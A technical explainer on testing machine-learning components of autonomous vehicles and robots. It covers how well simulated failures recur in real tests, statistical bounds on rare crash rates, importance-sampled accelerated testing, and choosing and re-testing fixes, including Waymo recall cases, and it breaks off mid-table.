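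Faults in control logic can also disappear outside the simulator. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes tests of a search-and-rescue drone's control software for faults such as ignoring a command to land. The team tried to reproduce six of the simulated faults in real flights, and four recurred. In one of those flights, the pilot had to take over to save the drone. The other two faults involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an action when the drone crosses it. The team blamed the simulator's model of the geofence. Timing is another possible explanation, since only 11 of the 1,080 simulated runs with an active geofence had failed.

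### More realism does not guarantee the same verdict

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications for their October 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap. Researchers tried to reduce the gap in 76% of the studies and only measured it in the rest. Perception was the most common single topic, with 84 studies. None treated localisation as a main aspect of the gap.

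The mapping sorts the main measurements into four groups: what the sensors or perception system produced, how the driving system behaved, how the vehicle moved, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one group, and only three from all four. Only 34 reported any safety outcome. Most of this research therefore can't show whether a more realistic image changed the car's behaviour or the test result.

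The mapping's main warning is that more realistic content does not by itself make pass/fail verdicts in simulation agree with those in physical tests. A better image may not change how the car behaves, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is braking at the last moment. *SimVerity* (2026), a study of when an agent's success in simulation carries over to physical devices, cites a five-level scale of model validity whose top level is agreement between verdicts.

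*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested a small car on an 11-metre indoor track and in a simulated copy of it, comparing 50 laps in each world for three lane-keeping networks. Steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the car's position in the lane did, and position determines whether the car has left the track. Biagiola and colleagues relied on a similar steering comparison to justify using a simulator of the same type of car as their "digital twin", so it may predict the real car's failures less well than the name suggests.

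The researchers then corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, and compared 285 simulated laps with 285 real ones. The outcomes matched in 58% of the pairs. One car did worse in 27% of the pairs, and the other did worse in 15%. The real car probably did worse in the larger group, since it left the track and couldn't recover in 191 laps, compared with 152 for the simulated car. If so, false confidence was the more common error.

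Patterns designed to mislead the networks produced the opposite result, causing failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 real ones. All ten differences were false alarms rather than false confidence. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes such patterns less effective. For all these results, the team trained separate copies of each network on simulated and real images, so some of the differences may come from the networks instead of the simulator.

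### Matched tests on a track

Fremont and colleagues tested one scenario with Baidu Apollo, the driving system used in many of the studies above. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, pausing partway. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before pausing and how long the pause lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

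About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. From these results, the team chose two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. They then ran the seven cases 23 times on the track, with a real car and a dummy:

- Of eight track runs of the unsafe cases, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The other three runs count as false alarms.
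- Of 15 track runs of the safe cases, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The exception, an instance of false confidence, came from a case close to the unsafe ones. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs for the two unsafe cases could be between about a quarter and nine-tenths. The track results also varied widely, with the smallest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs of one safe case.

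The difference between planned and actual timing explains only part of the mismatch. The team simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the actual timing from the recordings, and measured the worst mismatch between each pair of paths, in metres or seconds. The average was between 5.1 and 10.9 for the real path against the simulated ones, but only between 1.1 and 3.7 for the simulated paths against one another. The simulation's randomness was therefore too small to account for the mismatch with the real path.

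### Rates from different studies

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) ran a similar test with a small rover in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They added patches of noise to the camera images of the network that steers the rover along a taped track. They chose 30 patterns of patches that had caused failures in simulation and 30 that had not, and compared two simulated runs of each pattern with one physical run.

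In the table, runs missing from the middle column are false alarms, and runs missing from the right-hand column are false confidence:

| Test | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that also passed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 5 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
| Stocco and colleagues, small car with misleading patterns | 22 of 32 | 4 of 4 |
| Sohail and colleagues, rover | 58 of 61 | 31 of 59 |
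| *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, drone | 4 of 6 | not tested |

A team can't apply these rates to its own simulator, because they depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose. The real rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, so patterns picked at random would have caused failures 72% of the time. The simulator's 95% is better, but by less than it first appears. On the test track, only 6 of 23 runs (26%) were unsafe, so the simulator was also useful there, since 62.5% of the cases it picked out were unsafe.

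The rover's 28 instances of false confidence are harder to interpret. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room for the rover to recover. A simulated run also failed when the rover was too far from the centre of the track, whereas a real run failed only when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it. Some of the 28 runs may therefore have failed because the real test was harder, not because the simulator was inaccurate.

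### Finding which part of the gap matters

The 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems in four ways: in simulation only, with a real car that received simulated sensor data, with a real car whose real sensor data had virtual objects added to it (mixed reality), and with everything real. An end-to-end system steered by camera, and a modular system detected obstacles from lidar-like depth data. Both systems completed an easy course every time, however the researchers ran it. The modular system also had no trouble in an unfamiliar room. The other results differed sharply:

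| Runs that failed | Everything real | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the end-to-end system, simulation produced only false alarms at the bend and only false confidence in the unfamiliar room. For the modular system at the bend, it produced false confidence. Because the same simulator can err in both directions for the same network, a team can't correct for the gap between simulation and reality just by making the failure criterion stricter or looser.

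Perception was the main source of these differences. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the average difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The end-to-end system still left its lane in all five runs when it drove a real car using simulated images.

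This result may not generalise far. The researchers had trained the end-to-end network only on real images, and one trained on rendered images as well might have done better. Their simulator was also not fully photorealistic. The success of mixed reality was partly to be expected, since most of each picture came from the real camera.

### Learned simulators

Two newer techniques are meant to narrow the gap between simulated and real sensor data. Neural reconstruction turns recordings of a real place into a three-dimensional model that software can show from new viewpoints. A generative world model is a neural network that produces the sensor data itself and, in a closed loop, responds to the vehicle's actions. Of the 41 studies in the October 2026 mapping that generated or altered simulated content, 14 used diffusion models, 12 used generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image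 generator), and only 6 used neural rendering. The mapping covers peer-reviewed work found in May 2026, so it probably under-represents the newest systems.

A team can now start from a place where its vehicle has driven, instead of one that an artist has built. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of software agents that control physical machines, reports that simulations reconstructed from real set-ups can correlate well with real results when researchers use them to rank robot controllers. That helps a developer choose between two versions, but it doesn't establish that a particular simulated failure would occur in the real world, because a simulator can rank two versions correctly and still be wrong about which scenarios each one fails.

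The same review describes SureSim, a method that estimates real-world performance by combining many simulated runs with a few paired real runs. When the simulated and real results in those pairs correlated only weakly, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than using the real runs alone. A team that uses a learned simulator therefore still needs some paired real runs to find out how far to trust it.

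Failures are particularly hard to simulate with neural reconstruction. The recordings show the road from where the vehicle drove, but a failing vehicle often leaves that path, so the simulator has to produce views with less real data behind them. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a simulator that matches its recordings may not match reality once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. For a world model that generates data for several sensors, such as one Waymo has announced, they recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They also advise keeping the data for these checks separate from the simulator's training data.

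Generated images can also contain details that were not in the original scene. If the image generator adds a dark patch to the road and the driving system brakes for it, a reviewer may mistake the generator's error for a triggering condition.

### Choosing what to test physically

Time on a test track is scarce. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half day to do around 25 runs. A team with one day on a track can test only a handful of cases, especially if it repeats each one.

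That time is probably best spent testing one or two failures for each confirmed cause, rather than many from the same cluster. Serious failures should come first, followed by those that depend on rendered images. Within each group, it makes sense to choose a case that gives similar results every time in simulation. Fremont and colleagues expect such cases to be easier to reproduce, and note that a case with widely varying results may show that the driving system is too sensitive to small differences.

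Some of the runs should test cases that passed in simulation, since testing only the failures can't reveal false confidence. Stocco and colleagues proposed choosing passes in which the steering angle, the distance from the centre of the lane or the network's uncertainty was above the median. The car was probably closer to failing in these passes. This method would miss a case like the unfamiliar room if the simulated drive looked entirely normal, so a few randomly chosen passes are worth adding.

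Practical limits also affect which failures a team tests in the real world. The drone team didn't test a failure caused by GPS interference, because they couldn't control the interference outdoors. They also left out a failure that involved landing in a mode that could have caused a crash. The track team left out some unsafe cases that would have been hard to reproduce with their equipment. The report should list such cases as untested, so that nobody mistakes them for false alarms.

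Cheaper checks can answer some questions before anyone books a track:

| Suspected cause | Cheaper check | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The network misreads a shadow or marking | record real images of it and replay them through the network | whether the error would cause a system-level failure |
| The planner mishandles a certain kind of object | drive a real car and insert the object into the planner's list | whether perception would report the object that way |
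| The vehicle brakes or turns differently from the simulated one | drive a real car with simulated surroundings | whether real sensors would detect the hazard |
| Perception errors build up as the car drives | drive a real car with virtual objects added to its sensor data | whether the real object would look like the virtual one |

To check whether the shadow on the runway causes real failures, engineers could run the network on real clear-afternoon pictures from the wing camera and compare its estimates with the aircraft's measured position. If the estimates were accurate, the engineers could drop the shadow as an explanation for real failures under those conditions. If the estimates were wrong, they would still need a closed-loop test to find out whether the aircraft strayed.

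### When a failure does not recur

A real vehicle may pass because it didn't face the same test as the simulated one. The dummy may have set off half a second late, or the car may have started from a slightly different place. The team should simulate the run again with the actual timing and positions from the recording. If the new simulation passes, the track run didn't reproduce the conditions for the failure. If it still fails, the failure is much more likely to be a false alarm.

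A few safe track runs are good evidence against a failure that supposedly happens every time, but weak evidence against one that happens occasionally. If a failure occurs in half of all runs, two runs in a row will both be safe a quarter of the time by chance. Even after five safe runs, the failure rate could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

When a simulated failure doesn't recur in a real-world test, that result also applies only to the conditions tested. A network that handles a real shadow at noon in June may fail on a longer one in December, and a different trigger could expose the same weakness. The team can withdraw the claim that this scenario causes real failures, but should keep the record of the simulated failure in case a similar one turns up later.

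A failure that recurs in the real world may have a different cause than it had in simulation. One of the unsafe cases produced two unsafe runs out of four on the test track. After replaying the recordings, Fremont and colleagues concluded that in one run, which ended in the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed the other unsafe run to the planner, which had switched back and forth between giving way and driving on. If the team had attributed the simulated failure to perception, that run would have reproduced the failure without supporting the explanation. To check the explanation, the team has to compare what happened inside the system in simulation and on the track and, where possible, remove the suspected cause on the track and run the test again.

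## What simulation can say about rare failures

A track test can confirm that a failure happens outside the simulator, but it can't show how often the failure would happen in service. It takes far more evidence to show that failures like this are rarer than a given rate than to show that one can happen.

One valid run is enough to show that a failure can happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. In one run, another car edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path to avoid it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The team reported the problem, and Autoware's developers fixed it without needing to know how often cars get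 into that position on real roads.

The second claim depends on exactly that. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the failure rate as

$$p_\gamma=P_0\bigl(f(X)\le\gamma\bigr),$$

where $X$ is a traffic situation, $f$ is a safety score, $\gamma$ is the score below which a run counts as failed, and $P_0$ is the probability of each situation in ordinary traffic. If $P_0$ changes, the failure rate changes too, even though the car is the same.

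### What a series of passes is worth

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that $n$ passes leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

None of the 2,000 random runs of the commercial truck planner ended in a collision, so they show only that its collision rate in that scenario is below about 0.15%, or one in 667. This is a weak result because, at a rate of 0.15%, a truck that met a cut-in like this every 100 miles would have a collision every 67,000 miles from cut-ins alone. Drivers in Michigan have a crash of any kind about once every 333,000 miles, according to the figures Liu and colleagues use.

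Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for real driving in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. The 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013 correspond to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a mailing-list message sent four days after the Tempe crash, quotes the report's illustration: 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Less serious events need fewer miles because they are more common:

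| Event | Rate for human drivers | Miles without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death (US, 2013) | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Reported injury (US, 2013) | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Crash (Michigan, 2016–2021) | 3.00 per million miles | 1 million |

A good system can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

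Aerospace engineers encountered this problem long before. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list message, Ladkin (2025) complains that the later work on cars mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, whose work came almost 25 years earlier.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are random draws from the conditions the claim is about, and that the software stays the same. Two thousand small variations of one easy junction don't meet the first assumption.

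One way to get more out of fewer runs is to assume that a pass also covers similar cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, certify driving skills like this. Each passed case covers a neighbourhood of similar ones, and the neighbourhood is smaller when the case is harder. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, and the method aims for 95% confidence that it has the skill. Without the assumption, 36 passes rule out only failure rates above about 8% for cases chosen in the same way. (The team ran each case three times, but repeats don't add new cases.)

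In the cut-in example, the team assumed that the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case was zero, and much of the confidence comes from this assumption. The roundabout failure is evidence against the assumption, since Autoware got stuck only in a very specific position. The crashes that Sadeghi and colleagues caused with perception errors also tended to disappear after slight changes.

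### Turning a search into a rate

As the truck study showed, the percentage of a search's runs that fail is not a failure rate. In Warner and colleagues' tuning runs, changing only how fast the stress-testing agent learned, and nothing about the truck, moved that percentage between 3% and 96%.

Importance sampling can recover the rate. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution $q(x)$ that makes failures common, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for how much the search favoured it:

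$$\hat{P}(\text{fail})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ leads to failure}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the disturbance model, as before. If a disturbance was 500,000 times more likely in the search than under $p(x)$, a failure with that disturbance gets a weight of 1/500,000.

Suppose that a search makes 10,000 runs, that 5,000 of them fail, and that every failure has this weight. The estimated failure rate is

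$$\frac{5{,}000\times 0.000002}{10{,}000}=0.000001,$$

or one in a million, although half of the search's runs failed. The statistical error is only about 2% either way. With ordinary random runs, it would take about 30 million to estimate the same rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

Real weights are rarely equal, and a few large ones can dominate the result. Suppose one more run in the example had failed, with a weight of 0.01, under a disturbance that the search had almost never sampled. That failure would add one in a million to the estimate, doubling it. Before it turned up, there would have been no sign in the results that the estimate was too low.

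If the search never tries some of the disturbances that cause failures, the estimate leaves those failures out however long the search runs. The formula is unbiased only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible under $p(x)$. Stress testing that settles on one type of failure may break this condition in practice, even if it could in theory try any disturbance.

Long scenarios make the weights more uneven, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio is between 1 and 2, the weights of two 40-step runs can differ by a factor of up to about a trillion.

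### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

In the worked example, suppose the disturbances behind the failures are ten times as likely in reality as in the disturbance model. Every weight should then have been 20 in a million, and the true failure rate is 10 in a million. Increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million would cut the statistical error from 2% to 0.2%, which would make the estimate look more certain, but it would stay at one in a million.

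Small errors in a model can multiply into a large error in the estimated probability of a rare failure. If a failure takes 20 steps, and each step is 12% more likely in reality than in the model, the model underestimates the failure's probability by almost a factor of ten.

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on recordings of real traffic to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation of the error. Many traffic simulators assume that such errors follow a normal distribution, in which an error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. On average across the datasets, errors that large were about 71,000 times as common as they would be under a normal distribution.

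The team then simulated human drivers whose accelerations followed the normal model. These simulated drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. By the rule above, that puts their crash rate below 0.085 per million miles at 95% confidence. The real rate is about 2 per million, more than 20 times higher. The bound is calculated correctly, but it applies only to the simulated drivers.

Chen and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one in which the probability of an error larger than $s$ standard deviations is

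$$P(|\text{error}|>s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k},$$

with $a$ above zero and $k$ below it. Simulated human drivers then crashed 3.1 times per million miles, which is not statistically different from the real rate. With the typical values $a=5$ and $k=-0.21$, an error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of 3.7%.

That figure is suspiciously high, because at most 4% of values in any distribution can lie more than five standard deviations from the average. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the networks probably underestimated how much drivers vary. A normal distribution with this wider spread would put about 2% of errors beyond the same point. Most of the 71,000-fold gap may therefore come from the wrong spread rather than the wrong shape, although the shape matters more for larger errors. In either case, the tester is left with a model that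 described ordinary driving well but produced no crashes.

Simulated traffic can also be more dangerous than real traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that simulations of safety-critical events often overlook the emergency response of a driver who notices the danger and brakes or swerves. If the other simulated drivers never react, the tester will count crashes that real drivers would have prevented.

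### Failures the simulator cannot produce

Failures that the simulator can't produce still count towards the true failure rate. The collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix would be an example if no simulated vehicle is ever towed at an angle.

Suppose that one trip in 100,000 meets something that the simulator can't represent, and that the system fails on half of those trips. That adds

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

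or five failures per million trips. If each run in the worked example stands for a trip, the estimate of one in a million leaves out five-sixths of the failures, even if its disturbance model is perfect. A developer who fixed every failure that the simulator could find would reduce the true rate only from six in a million to five.

The operator can't measure this missing part in simulation, but can measure it in real driving by logging every event that the simulator couldn't have produced, whether or not the vehicle handled it well. By the same rule, the operator needs 300,000 trips without such an event to show with 95% confidence that they occur on fewer than one trip in 100,000. This is still a lot of driving, and someone has to recognise the events. But it is easier than waiting for the failures themselves, because the events are twice as common as the failures here, and may be far more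 common than failures for a system that usually handles such events well.

A simulation can leave out almost everything of interest about an ML component. Many tests of rare failures skip perception and give the planner the true positions of other vehicles. The failure rate from such a test excludes failures that begin when perception misses a pedestrian or misreads a shadow.

### Accelerated testing

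*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the problem that the best simulation methods try to solve. Dangerous events are rare, and each involves many variables, so most driving data contain very little information about them. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from. In perception, ordinary examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for correcting such imbalances usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

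By 2021, Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles. If all of those miles had tested one version of the software in realistic traffic, and no simulated crash had been fatal, they would have been enough to show a fatality rate far below that of human drivers. But each major change to the software can require new tests, so developers need a faster method.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, developed one at the University of Michigan. (This is a different group from the one behind ROCAS.) They start with realistic traffic and make it dangerous only at selected moments:

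1. From recordings of real motorway driving, calculate how often drivers choose each of 33 manoeuvres in each situation. The manoeuvres are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration or braking.
2. In the simulation, consider every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make next. Multiply its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the test car. The product is its criticality.
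3. If any vehicle has a total criticality above a threshold, select the one with the highest total. All the others keep driving naturally.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$, let the selected vehicle drive naturally too. Otherwise, choose its manoeuvre in proportion to criticality.
5. Record how much likelier this made the chosen manoeuvre, and use the ratios to weight any crash.

The weights stay manageable because the search changes only 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres around the test car. Step 4 keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, which an unbiased estimate requires. Step 2 estimates the chance of a crash using a simple stand-in for the test car. If the stand-in is inaccurate, the weights correct for that, but the method needs more runs.

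The researchers tested two simple driving programs, one that used standard traffic formulas and one that had learned by trial and error. Each test covered 400 metres. The table gives the number of tests that each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| | Formula-based car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance between crashes | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
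| Tests needed in accelerated traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

In the accelerated traffic, the learned car crashed in 4.6% of tests, or about once every five miles. After weighting, the rate was one crash every 1.54 million miles.

Feng and colleagues also ran the ordinary tests, and the two methods gave the same rates within the margin of error, both overall and for each type of crash. This is strong evidence that the weighting works, but not that the traffic is realistic, because both methods used the same traffic model. The team found that speeds and gaps between vehicles in the model closely matched those in real driving. But these are features of ordinary driving, and the crashes missing from Chen and colleagues' normal model show that a model can match ordinary driving well without matching dangerous behaviour. The simulation was also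 crude in places. Vehicles chose a manoeuvre once a second and completed every lane change within that second.

The researchers list the lack of perception tests as a limitation of the method. They suggest extending it to conditions such as weather if someone can measure how hard each condition is for a perception system. A later version from the same university uses neural networks to decide when other vehicles should become dangerous, and trains them only on the critical moments. Liu and Feng explain that if the ordinary moments contribute nothing on average to what the network learns, leaving them out removes most of the random variation without changing the result. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that if one moment in a million is critical, the variation falls by a factor of at least a million. According to the US National Science Foundation article *Researchers leverage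 AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, this version also focused mainly on moving objects and road layout and left weather for later.

The newest test, of Autoware at the simulated Mcity, adds human error. At each step, a simulated driver has some chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The driver may then cut in dangerously or run a red light. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. Simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan.

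This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the errors to reproduce crash statistics. Chen and colleagues' evidence (3.1) is more convincing in this respect, since they fitted their model to ordinary driving and didn't adjust it to match crashes. Crash statistics for human drivers also can't show how people react to a self-driving car that behaves oddly, for instance by stopping in a roundabout.

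In about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The planner received the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate covers only mistakes made with perfect perception, and the full system would probably do worse. The result is also little evidence of how well the method handles very rare failures, because at one crash every 332 miles, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have given a reasonable estimate.

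The published formula for choosing dangerous manoeuvres is also a problem, because as printed it can't be a probability distribution. It takes probabilities that already add up to 1 and multiplies them by 3,000, and it has no separate term for natural driving like the one in the 2021 method. The software may handle this correctly, but a reader can't check the weights from the formula alone.

None of this affects the individual failures the test found. Besides the roundabout problem, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car that was facing a red one, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation. Accelerated testing is therefore already useful for finding planning failures, even where its crash rates depend on doubtful assumptions.

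### Adding a few real miles

Methods such as SureSim, mentioned earlier, use a few paired real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. The basic idea is to add the average difference within the pairs to the simulated result:

$$\hat{r}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i).$$

The first term is the failure rate in $N$ simulated runs, with $s_j=1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass. The second term corrects that rate using $n$ pairs, where $r_i$ is the real result and $s_i$ is the simulated one. The pairs have to be a random sample of the conditions the claim covers.

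This works well when failures are common, but for rare failures the correction has the same limit as before. Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in a million, and 1,000 pairs all pass both in simulation and in reality. The correction is zero, but at 95% confidence the real vehicle could still fail in up to 0.3% of runs that pass in simulation, or 3,000 in a million. Reducing this uncertainty to one in a million would take three million pairs.

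Real miles are more useful for checking the inputs to the simulation. Suppose a certain kind of late cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000 in the disturbance model, but on one in 1,000 in reality. Over 5,000 real trips, the operator would see about five of these cut-ins, while the model predicts an average of 0.5. The operator can discover this tenfold error long before any of those cut-ins causes a crash. The same check works for missed detections and position errors, as long as something more accurate than the tested sensors records where everything was.

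The operator also has to check which events occur together. If late cut-ins and missed detections are both more common in heavy rain, multiplying their separate probabilities will underestimate how often they coincide, even if each probability is correct.

Near misses are much more common than crashes, but they can mislead a developer who uses them to compare how safe two systems are. In the 2021 study, the learned car kept smaller gaps in ordinary traffic than the formula-based car but crashed only a third as often. Ranking the two by how closely they followed other vehicles would have wrongly made the learned car look more dangerous.

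A claimed failure rate depends on all of the following assumptions:

| Assumption | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The search can reach every kind of failure | keep some natural behaviour in the search; compare it with random runs on a version that fails more often | a rare failure with a large weight |
| Other road users behave realistically | compare rare manoeuvres and crashes with data not used to build the model | reactions to self-driving cars |
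| Perception errors have the right probabilities | compare the error model with recordings set aside for the purpose | long runs of errors too rare to be in the recordings |
| The simulator contains the important hazards | log real events that it couldn't have produced | hazards that nobody has met or recognised |
| A simulated failure means a real one | repeat a random sample of failures and passes with the real vehicle | disagreements rarer than about 3 in $n$ |

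Sadeghi and colleagues ran the third kind of check. They fitted their error model to 90% of a set of recorded scenes and tested it on the other 10%, where it reproduced the detector's errors reasonably well. This is evidence that the model reproduces typical errors, but a sequence of errors that occurs once in a million trips is unlikely to be in either part of the data.

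## Fixing, re-testing and presenting the evidence

Once a team has confirmed a cause, it can retrain the ML component, change another part of the system, restrict when or where the system operates, or add a monitor for the triggering condition. Knowing the cause rules out some of these options but rarely leaves only one. For example, TaxiNet's developers could perhaps have fixed its shadow problem by adding new training images, making the controller more tolerant, banning operation on clear afternoons, or adding a check that rejects images with a strong shadow.

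### Choosing a fix

Retraining is the only one of these fixes that improves the network itself. It makes most sense when the cause is a gap in the training data, and in an end-to-end system there may be little else to repair. But it can change the network's behaviour everywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. TaxiNet got worse overall when its developers added training images only from around the intersection where it failed.

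A change to another component is usually quicker, and engineers can read the code they have changed. It can also protect against more than the confirmed cause. For example, a planner that slows down whenever an object's class keeps changing would help with many perception errors, whatever their cause. But the network still makes the errors, and a later update to either component can bring the failure back.

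Restricting operation is the fastest option, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the cause. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, and drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report in May. A restriction like this works only if the operator can predict the triggering condition. Weather forecasts and school timetables make that possible for floods and school buses, but there is no equivalent for a pickup truck being towed at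 an angle.

A monitor can deal with conditions that nobody can predict, as long as it detects them in time and the system has something safe to do next. When the conditions are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that the triggering condition occurs on one trip in 1,000, and that the monitor detects it 95% of the time and gives a false alarm on 2% of other trips. In 100,000 trips it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. Stopping the car at every alarm would disrupt the service, and a person who has to review every alarm may get used to letting the car continue.

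For a serious failure, it seems best to restrict operation first and lift the restriction once a more permanent fix has passed its tests.

### Why the old failures are a poor test of the repair

To test a fix, a team has to run the failing scenarios again, but the result will make the fix look better than it is.

Some failing scenarios can pass on a re-test even if the fix did nothing. In the earlier example of a flaky simulator, 15 of the 35 failing scenarios fail only half the time. If the team re-ran all 35 without changing anything, seven or eight would pass, so a useless fix would seem to have repaired a fifth of the failures. The team can detect this by re-running the old version alongside the new one.

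A bigger problem is that the engineers designed the fix around these particular scenarios. Suppose that a system fails in 500 of 10,000 scenarios, and that the team found 100 of these failures and worked from them:

| Scenarios | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures that the team worked from | 100 | 10 |
| 400 failures that the team never found | 400 | 240 |
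| 9,500 scenarios that used to pass | 0 | 95 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 345 |

The team would report a 90% success rate if it re-tested only the failures it started from. But the true failure rate has fallen by only 31%, because the fix works less well on failures the team hadn't seen and has broken 1% of the scenarios that used to work.

To measure the real effect, the team can draw a new random sample of $n$ scenarios and run both versions on each. If $b$ scenarios fail only with the old version and $c$ fail only with the new one, the estimated drop in the failure rate is

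$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Over all 10,000 scenarios in the example, $b$ = 250 and $c$ = 95, so the failure rate drops by 1.55 percentage points, from 5% to 3.45%. In a small sample, a fix can appear to work by chance. If only seven scenarios change result, five or more of them would improve 23% of the time even if the fix made no difference on balance.

Random scenarios contain few failures, so the team should also create new variations of the original failure that nobody used when designing the fix. They should then search the new version for failures from scratch, because a search aimed at the old version's weaknesses may miss those of the new one. If the engineers use a new failure to adjust the fix, it counts as an old failure from then on, and they need fresh scenarios for the next round.

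### Waymo's school-bus recall

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. Then Waymo released software dated 20 August with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. The failure came from the combination of the two parts, so testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed it. The filing does not specify whether that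 method was a neural network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August software widely |
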